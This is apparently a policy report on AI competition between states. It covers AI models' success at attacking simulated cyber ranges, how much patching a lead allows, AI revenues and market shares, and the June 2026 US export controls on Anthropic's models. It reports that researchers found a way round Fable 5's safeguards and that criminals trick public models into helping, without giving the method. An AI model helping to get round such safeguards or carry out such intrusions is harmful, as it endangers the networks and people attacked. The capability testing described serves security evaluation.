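| Tasks ending in arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 20 on average | 0 | 0 |
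| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking until Kimi K3 came out. Kimi K3 did better on both tests but was still far behind the American models.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference on ExploitBench. A model that could reach the last stage 7% of the time would fail all 41 tasks only about once in 20 tries. The network result is less certain. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 30% would do no better about 15% of the time. The ExploitBench tasks all come from one piece of software, so they may not indicate how well a model would attack anything else.

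The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody was defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route for the attacker to find.

The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, which block many hacking requests in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap therefore matters most to a government that can get an American model without safeguards. An ordinary criminal, who would have to trick the public version of an American model into helping, might find Kimi K3 more useful.

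The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at general tasks. If Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, as an American official has alleged, those answers would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. This explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, safeguards meant to prevent misuse also help protect the American lead.

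### How much difference a few months can make

Models have improved at these attacks very quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 NCSC report on how the best public models performed in a realistic simulated attack on a company. The best model of early 2026 completed more than half of the attack, nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones.

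AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, a simulated research company with stronger security and no way in left on purpose. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it with their safeguards off. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

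All three models came out between July and November 2026, so the model that always failed and the one that always succeeded were released about four months apart. If two states' best models had been separated by the same gap, only the leading state could have broken into this network with AI alone.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 for a successful attack, while GPT-6 Astra needed about 43 hours and $429. Even a small criminal group could afford an attack at these prices. The models also did original research, testing theories about how the systems worked and building their own tools.

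But the attack was easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the network's setup gave the models more access at the start, and the testers turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems were responding to the intrusion. It was also small and had no cloud services or real users. The NCSC considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards. It expects defenders could probably detect such attacks, which helps only if they respond in time.

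### What first access brought defenders

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Fear of such abilities reportedly led to the June 2026 order. Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before an attacker does.

Anthropic gave selected partners access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April as in an average month of 2025, according to Anthropic. The figure doesn't measure prevented attacks, and many of the bugs may have been minor. But the fixes benefited anyone using Firefox, including people in countries whose governments had no access to the model.

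Other software makers also repaired far more flaws. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in October alone.

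AI had helped defenders before Mythos Preview. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw, known only to attackers, in the widely used SQLite database software. The developers fixed it before anyone used it in an attack. Security companies also say AI has cut the time they need to investigate an incident from hours to minutes.

Anthropic's fear that Beijing could get such a model first is reasonable, and China could fear the same of the United States. How a government uses its head start matters as much as how many months it lasts.

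### How long the advantage lasts

Suppose the leading state's model finds a large number of flaws, and the state reports all of them to the software's makers. The rival gets an equally good model some months later and finds the same flaws. By then, owners have repaired some of their systems, and the rival can attack only those that are still open. If owners repair a share *r* of the remaining open flaws each month, the share still open after a lead of *L* months is:

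(1 − *r*)^*L*

If owners repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month, about 27% are still open after eight months. The table shows results for other repair rates and leads. These numbers are illustrative.

| Repaired each month | Still open after 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 54% | 29% |
| 15% | 52% | 27% | 14% | 2% |
| 30% | 24% | 6% | 1% | Less than 0.1% |

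If the leader reports the flaws, a longer lead helps defenders by giving them more time to repair their systems. Faster repair can help as much as a longer lead. Repairing 30% of the remaining flaws each month for four months leaves 24% open, slightly less than the 27% left after repairing 15% a month for eight months.

If the leader stays ahead, its advantage continues even after a rival matches one of its models. Each new model finds software flaws that earlier ones missed, so defenders with access to it get another head start.

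### Keeping flaws secret

A government could also keep the flaws secret and use them for spying or war. Software makers would then eliminate only the flaws that others reported or that they happened to remove while rewriting code. If this closed 2% of the remaining flaws each month, about 85% would still be open after eight months, and the leader could have used any of them in the meantime.

Secrecy is dangerous for the leader too, because the leader usually runs much of the same software as its rivals. When a rival's model catches up, it can find 85% of the flaws still open instead of 27%, including flaws in the leader's own hospitals, banks and power stations. The leader could quietly repair its most important networks first, but it can't fix a popular browser or operating system for its own citizens without also fixing it for everyone else who installs the update. Secrecy makes most sense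 for software that only the rival uses, or just before a planned attack.

Anthropic expects that a government could put new abilities of this kind to use within weeks. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing, because governments don't publish their collections of secret flaws and successful spies leave as few traces as possible. This part of the cyber advantage could matter most in a conflict, but there is very little public evidence about it.

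Reporting flaws also carries a risk, because attackers can learn from each update that older versions have a weakness. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws, according to The Record. Organisations that install the updates quickly will be safer, but the rest may be in more danger. In an assessment, the NCSC expects that by 2027 AI tools will have increased attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

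### The attacks of autumn 2026

For several months after Mythos Preview appeared, defenders repaired flaws at record rates, but officials saw no matching rise in attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that there had still been no such rise, and in early November the NCSC said much the same about the exploitation of flaws.

On 24 November, however, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors had said that attackers were using automated hacking software designed to test defences. The best known of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

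American agencies described a similar change. On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns worldwide since at least October, against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's required term for AI, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), so the warning does not mean that attackers had systems more capable than any person. The American cyber-defence agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

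These statements are good evidence that attackers now use AI routinely, but they give no figures for the harm done. Part of the rise may reflect how easy the tools are to notice, since the NCSC says they make a lot of noise on a network. The FBI did not identify those responsible, though it had said in an earlier alert that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex.

The NCSC blamed the rise largely on the availability of hacking software, combined with cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones. It found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attackers therefore seem to have gained more from the spread of fairly good models than from anyone's lead at the frontier.

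That finding has two limits. The NCSC can describe only the attacks it knows about, and a state using the best available model and secret flaws would be hard to catch. Newer models may also be able to break in when defenders make fewer basic mistakes. Zero Energy followed many of the recommended practices, and the two strongest models still got through it, although nobody was there to respond.

States are already behind much of the most serious cyber activity. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a lecture in which Horne said the NCSC had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical British infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. The agency believed about three-quarters were linked to states.

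### Whether AI favours attack or defence

In a 2017 article, the political scientist Rebecca Slayton argues that the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace depends on what it costs each side to build and manage a capable organisation, and that these costs differ greatly from one attacker or defender to another. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on her article to reject as too simple the common claim that attackers have the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything. AI shifts the balance towards the side whose costs it reduces more.

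Attackers can probably use AI more easily than defenders at present. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake loses one attempt and can start again, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's records system may do as much harm as a hacker. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

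One possible compromise is the FBI's advice that organisations let software cut off stolen accounts and isolate infected machines automatically, and have people review those decisions afterwards. Organisations would respond faster but have some unnecessary interruptions. Defenders also know their own networks and can repair a flaw permanently, whereas an attacker who loses access has to find another way in.

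Many organisations lack the staff and equipment to use AI in their own defence, while the attackers who target them get better tools. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2025 paper by Murphy and Stone on these "trailing-edge" organisations, which have little money and run old systems.

Suppose that, in the earlier illustration, half of all organisations repair 27% of their open flaws each month and the other half repair only 3%. The average repair rate in the first month is still 15%, but after eight months 43% of the flaws are still open, compared with 27% in the earlier illustration. About nine-tenths of those are in the slow half. Doubling the fast half's repair rate would reduce the total only to 39%, while raising the slow half's rate to 10% a month would reduce it to 26%.

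A leading state could therefore have the world's best defensive model and still leave its small hospitals, councils and suppliers open to attack. Helping those organisations repair their systems may protect the country more than giving its best defenders a better model.

### What open-weight release does to the advantage

The advantage ends for everyone at once when a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In July, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The security company XBOW, quoted by Aspen Digital, said that GLM-5.2 would have been "the next Mythos" if it had come out six months earlier.

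Later Chinese models fit this estimate. In October the security company Irregular found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). UK AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June. Once its weights came out in November, hackers could download abilities that had been at the frontier about five months earlier. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

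If the same delay applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, a downloadable model could match it between about March and June 2027. The NCSC also expects open models to reach this level during 2027. Software makers that get early access to the best American models have until then to find and fix flaws. After that, the attackers most likely to benefit are those who can't build or steal a frontier model, including criminal groups and smaller states.

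The United States' advantage over China is therefore different from its advantage over everyone else. If Beijing stopped its developers from publishing their best models, criminals would have to wait longer for these abilities, but Chinese intelligence services could get them just as soon. The American advantage over China depends on how good China's best private models are. The estimated lag of four to seven months is for models that anyone can download, so the Chinese government may be less far behind.

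## Whether a lead brings economic dominance

Economic dominance could mean that the leading state's economy grows faster than its rivals', that its companies take most of the profits from AI, or that the rest of the world relies on its models. A state can achieve one of these without the others. By autumn 2026, American AI developers were earning about ten times as much as Chinese ones, yet Chinese models accounted for most of the usage on two platforms that give software developers access to many companies' models. There was still little evidence that AI was making the American economy grow faster than its competitors.

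### What a difference in growth would do

If one economy grows by 10% a year and another by 3%, the first nearly doubles in size relative to the second in ten years. Relative to its rival, its government could then afford almost twice as many ships, satellites and data centres as before.

CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) reports that some heads of frontier AI companies expect growth this fast, with predictions of 10% to 20% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to take these predictions seriously. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total mental work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does as much research as people do, technology should advance much faster.

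Most economists expect less, because chips and data centres take time to build and new technologies spread slowly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* quotes two lower estimates for the United States. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. In late 2025 Anthropic estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. If the United States got the whole gain and its rivals got nothing, AI would enlarge its economy relative to theirs by less than 1% over a decade on Acemoglu's estimate, and by about a fifth on Anthropic's. Models have improved much since both estimates, so the true figures may be higher.

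But a rival would probably get some benefit from AI within ten years. Suppose two economies of the same size each grow by 3% a year until they adopt advanced AI, and then grow at the same faster rate. The table shows how much larger the leader's economy becomes.

| Growth with advanced AI | Rival starts 8 months late | Rival starts 2 years late | Rival gets no benefit for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
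| 10% a year | 4% | 14% | 93% |
| 20% a year | 11% | 36% | 361% |

A rival that starts eight months late therefore loses very little, even if AI transforms both economies. But the economic gap would keep widening if growth kept accelerating. As in Ding's theory, the important delay is how long firms take to use AI well, not the gap between two countries' best models.

### How the gains could divide between countries

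International Monetary Fund economists Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) modelled the world economy in *The Global Impact of AI* and found that AI could boost growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income countries. In their model, a country's gain depends on how much of its work AI can affect, how well prepared it is, and whether it can get the data and technology it needs. They conclude that better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not remove it. Even with good internet access, a country where most people farm has less work that a language model can speed up.

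The IMF model compares groups of countries and doesn't estimate what a state gains from having the best AI. In that model, Germany and Japan could do well without a frontier developer, as long as they had access to good AI models. A leading state could therefore slow other countries' growth by withholding its AI models.

The model implies that much of the gain from AI could reach people as cheaper or better services at home, without helping the country's exporters take business from foreign competitors. Countries usually get richer by becoming better at making things they can export, such as cars. Wages then rise across the economy, and local services such as haircuts become more expensive. AI, by contrast, has a large effect on work that a country does not trade.

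The American labour market lets firms cut jobs and reorganise quickly, so they may see gains from AI sooner, but heavy job losses could turn voters against it. CFR expects Europe to gain more slowly, with less disruption, and thinks the United States and China will not necessarily benefit most from the technology they lead in.

### What businesses have gained so far

A quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Using AI is much more common than earning money from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before.

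In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, which CFR cites, only 7% said they used AI significantly, while 31% used it moderately, 33% infrequently and 27% not at all. The American and European surveys used different questions, so they can't show which side is ahead, but both suggest that most firms have hardly begun to use AI.

Software should be among the first industries to benefit, because models write code well. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not keep pace even with releases. A team that writes nearly three times as much code still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it.

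Better models may remove some of these delays, but the best ones cannot yet take over whole jobs. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that in November it tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own offices, and that none met the standard it sets for employees.

Economy-wide figures are harder to interpret. CNAS says researchers are beginning to see AI's effects in American productivity data, but others dispute this. In March 2026 then Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell said that productivity had started rising four or five years earlier, before generative AI could have caused it. Even a clear rise would not prove that the United States benefited from having the best models, because companies in London or Seoul can usually buy them too.

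### How quickly an ability becomes cheap

A company can charge a high price for something no other company can offer, but in AI that advantage doesn't last long. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study which found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

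At that rate, matching today's frontier would cost about 5.5 times less after eight months:

13^(8/12) ≈ 5.5

A task that costs $1 today would cost about 18 cents by then. Costs fall even faster for new abilities. When a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold a year. If the 75-fold rate lasted for eight months, the $1 task would then cost about 6 cents. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down.

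Cheap Chinese models are only part of the reason AI prices are falling. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did the same for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open models are less of a threat to the leading developers than they appear, because the leaders' own models keep getting cheaper too. That helps the leaders keep customers, but they still have to charge less for the same work.

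The 13-fold fall applies to answering benchmark questions, not to finished work. A company using AI for its accounts also pays for repeated attempts, for checking and for the person who signs off the result, and these costs probably fall more slowly. Nils Lehr commented on the article that investors have allowed AI companies to sell at a loss, so part of the fall may come from a subsidy that could end.

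*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that a fixed level of performance becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while the cost of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold. A developer can therefore earn a lot from its best model, but only if it soon builds a better one. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. It similarly concluded that a company that stopped improving its models would struggle to keep its advantage unless it offered other useful services.

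### Who earns the money

American developers have been very good at selling the newest abilities. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives the research firm Rhodium Group's estimates of the companies' annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve).

| Developer | Annualised revenue, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
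| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion |

Anthropic and OpenAI together earned about ten times as much as the six Chinese companies combined. The true difference is probably smaller, because the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to models and leave out what AI adds to their other businesses. But the two American companies clearly earned far more than competitors with cheaper products, even with a lead of only a few months.

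Large AI revenues do not necessarily mean large profits, because computing is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to almost $40 billion a year, or about 60% of its annualised revenue, before staff costs. The cloud companies are spending even more. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts American data-centre investment at around $800 billion in 2026, against $139 billion for the 13 Chinese companies it surveyed. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had a combined free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment) of $191 billion in 2025, but only $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They raised a net $163 billion in debt in those six months.

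Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have the same problem on a smaller scale. Their combined free cash flow fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Companies in both countries are betting on profits that haven't arrived, but the American companies are betting five or six times as much. If those profits never come, the United States will still have the data centres, but it will also have a lot of debt.

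A large share of the spending goes to suppliers. CNAS points out that chip companies have already earned substantial revenue from AI, while it is still unclear how developers of models and applications will become profitable. Some of that money goes abroad, so Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands profit from the American lead too.

CNAS describes four markets for AI: businesses, consumers, governments, and the developer's own internal use. It is unsure how much of the total will go to "good enough" models that many companies can supply. Internal use could matter most to a state that was far ahead, because a developer there could keep its best model private and use it to design medicines or improve its own products. Falling prices for AI would not reduce the profit on a medicine that only the leader's model could discover. But so far, Anthropic and OpenAI make most of their money by selling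 access to their models.

The two companies' $105 billion is also only about 0.3% of American output, which is roughly $30 trillion a year. Even ten times as much would add less to American power than a few years of unusually fast growth.

### Why Chinese developers earn so little from popular models

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it. Rhodium found that cloud platforms hosting Chinese models usually pay the original developer nothing, according to the Huxiu article *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). When an American company runs Kimi on an American cloud, the profit can stay in the United States.

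This can happen quickly. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* describes an Epoch AI study of what happened after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026. Within a day, 12 other companies were selling access to the model on OpenRouter. By 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Total use of the model rose by 17%, but Z.ai's share of it fell from 88% to 22%. In the same study, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

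Chinese developers are trying to change this. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to sign a commercial agreement. Moonshot has reportedly sought up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from hosting K3. Dina (2026) reported in July, in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*, that Goldman Sachs thought other developers might charge platforms too. If that worked, Chinese companies would earn more, but their models would lose some of the price advantage that made them popular.

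### Whose models the world uses

Which country appears to lead in AI use depends heavily on how use is counted. Most counts measure tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each usually a little shorter than a word. In the week to 22 November 2026, customers used 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that the six Chinese models in the top nine accounted for 111 trillion of these tokens and the three American models for 19 trillion. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine.

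Chinese models trail in spending. 智通财经's *里昂：中国AI模型占token用量份额升至约65%* (2026) cites an estimate by the brokerage CLSA that they had 65% of OpenRouter's tokens in September but only 30% of the money, because they cost about 80% less. The web-hosting company Vercel runs a similar service, and its open-weight figures cover four developers, all Chinese. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports that open-weight models handled 56% of Vercel's tokens in August for 14% of estimated spending. heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported in October that their token share had passed 70%.

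Among ordinary chatbot users, American models have kept a large lead over Chinese ones. CFR cites a RAND study of visits to the websites of major American and Chinese models in 135 countries. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, raised the Chinese share of visits to 13% within two months, but by August 2025 that share had fallen back to about 6% and the American share was 93%. Chinese models gained most in Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America.

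| Measure | Chinese share | What it misses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter tokens, September 2026 | 65% | Direct sales, chatbots, models on customers' own machines | 智通财经 |
| OpenRouter spending, September 2026 | 30% | The same | 智通财经 |
| Vercel tokens, August 2026 | 56% | The same, and other Chinese developers | Vaughan-Nichols |
| Vercel spending, August 2026 | 14% | The same, and any discounts | Vaughan-Nichols |
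| Revenue of eight developers, September 2026 | 9% | Google and other developers, cloud companies' income from open models | China Money Network |
| Visits to chatbot websites, August 2025 | 6% | Phone apps, use by software, everything since | CFR |

Price explains the difference between tokens and spending, but the choice of platform also affects the figures. OpenRouter and Vercel attract developers who want to compare models and switch between them, while a bank with a large contract usually buys directly from Anthropic or a cloud company. Neither platform covers most of the Chinese home market, where ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users.

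Tokens are also a poor measure of how much work gets done. An agent may reread its own earlier work dozens or hundreds of times while finishing one task. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that the share of the company's tokens sent by agents rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% by November. A cheap model that needs many attempts can also use more tokens than a better one that succeeds on the first.

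Chinese models also lead in downloads, which are even harder to interpret. One download may serve a million customers through a cloud service, while another may be a student trying the model once. But unlike the other measures, downloads reflect the spread of models that run privately and never appear in sales figures.

Chinese models therefore probably have a much smaller share of worldwide spending than of tokens on OpenRouter. They lead among developers who choose by price, while American models lead among paying customers and, outside China, among chatbot users.

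### How easily customers leave

A large market share gives a state lasting power only if customers stay. On Vercel's service, changing models takes one line of code, and Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) shows that customers switch often. Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April 2026 to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from less than 1% to about a quarter. Among thousands of regular customers, three in five changed at least a quarter of their model mix between June and July. Models added in the previous six months handled 81% of July's tokens.

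Anthropic's Fable 5 returned on 1 July after the export-control suspension. Use soon recovered to its earlier level, but nine in ten teams using it that month had not used it before. Demand for the best model lasted through the interruption, although many of the original customers apparently did not come back.

Vercel's customers may switch more readily than most. A hospital that has tested one model for safety, or a ministry whose staff know one company's tools, will switch more slowly. Data centres and cloud contracts are even harder to replace, so a state that wants the world to run on its technology would probably gain more lasting influence from them than from the model itself. This is one reason Washington promotes exports of all three together.

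### Which tasks reward the best model

Vercel found that customers decide how capable a model a task needs, then choose by price among the models that are good enough. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens in July, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the money. Consumer assistants moved from Google's models to DeepSeek's cheapest one. American developers do not lead in every product, since Chinese developers received about 70% of the money spent on generating video.

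Many customers use both American and Chinese models. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026) describes Ruben Garcia Jr., a developer in Dallas who spends about $700 a month on AI. He spends $500 of that on Claude and ChatGPT, which he uses for the hardest planning and for checking results. The other $200 goes to three Chinese models, which do about 90% of the tasks, including coding and speech recognition.

The choice depends mostly on what a mistake costs. Rhodium found that a standard task costs $0.04 to $0.50 on leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 on the strongest Claude model. Suppose a Chinese model costs $0.25 a task and succeeds 90% of the time, while the best American model costs $3 and succeeds 98% of the time. If each failure costs *F* dollars to put right, the American model is cheaper overall when:

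3 + 0.02*F* < 0.25 + 0.10*F*

This is true when *F* is more than about $34. The success rates are only illustrative, but they show why a cheap model can handle most tasks without earning most of the revenue. A mislabelled photograph or mistranslated product review costs much less than $34 to fix. A fault in a payment system, or a mistake in planning a week's work for a team of agents, can cost thousands. Giving the Chinese model away free would raise the threshold only to about $38, so a lower price alone can't make it the better choice for tasks where mistakes are expensive. Halving the American model's price would lower the threshold to about $16 and make that model the better choice for many more tasks.

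The best model is also worth paying for when only the first to finish is rewarded, as in patenting a drug or finding an undiscovered software flaw. Translation, transcription, customer service and document sorting mostly need a model that is good enough. For these tasks, a model that a company can afford to run millions of times may be more useful than a slightly more capable one.

These categories change over time. In July, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 became the first open-weight models on Vercel's service to do a meaningful share of the work that closed models had dominated, even though they cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. The leading developers can keep their high incomes only by finding new tasks that cheaper models cannot yet do.

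Selling access to the best AI models is a good business, and at present it is mostly an American one. It would amount to economic dominance only if tasks that require the very best model became a large part of the world economy and rivals could not do them for years. If the lead is only a matter of months, other countries can soon buy or download much the same ability for a fraction of the original price, and their gains depend mainly on how well their own firms use it.

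## Licensing: how a leading state can grant or withdraw access to its models

A state can turn its lead in AI into leverage only if its government can decide who may use the models. In June 2026 the US government decided who could use two of Anthropic's models, and for two weeks no customer in the United States or abroad could use either.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each request and block those that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, who used it to defend networks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military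 intelligence* (2026)).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that it now needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic failed to comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the restriction did not cover. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, for example, had to write his newsletter without Fable 5 (*Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (2026)).

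Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic described these organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

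He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique that prompted the order more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing time for tests. The company was still working with officials to extend access to Mythos 5 to other partners at home and abroad, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

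### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but gave no technical details. A report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused. He also said the technique gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon".

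Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said the technique had uncovered only a few minor, known software flaws. In later tests, it found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If that is right, Chinese intelligence could have done the same work with a Chinese model.

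Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

The order is easiest to defend as a decision that officials had to make quickly. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and Anthropic had said that somebody would probably find a general way round them eventually. On 12 June officials had a credible report of one way round and could not be sure how much further it went. They could reverse a shutdown within weeks, but not a successful attack on a power grid. If a shutdown costs $500 million, for example, it is worth ordering when it removes a 1% chance of an attack that would do more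 than $50 billion of damage. The order also led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards and agree to closer government testing within 18 days.

This defence works only if the shutdown removes the danger. An attacker who could do the same thing with GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 would lose little without Fable 5. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, which is hard to reconcile with the alarm over Fable 5. The defence is even weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks officials overstated the added risk.

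The politics also made people suspicious. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that no other agency had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global (2026)).

### What export-control law covers

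The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences to export goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the detailed rules. It normally publishes rules that apply to everyone, but it can also tell a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for particular exports. These letters take effect at once, can stay confidential and need no public consultation. The bureau has used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

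Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before. The other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick used it to restrict citizens of every country. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

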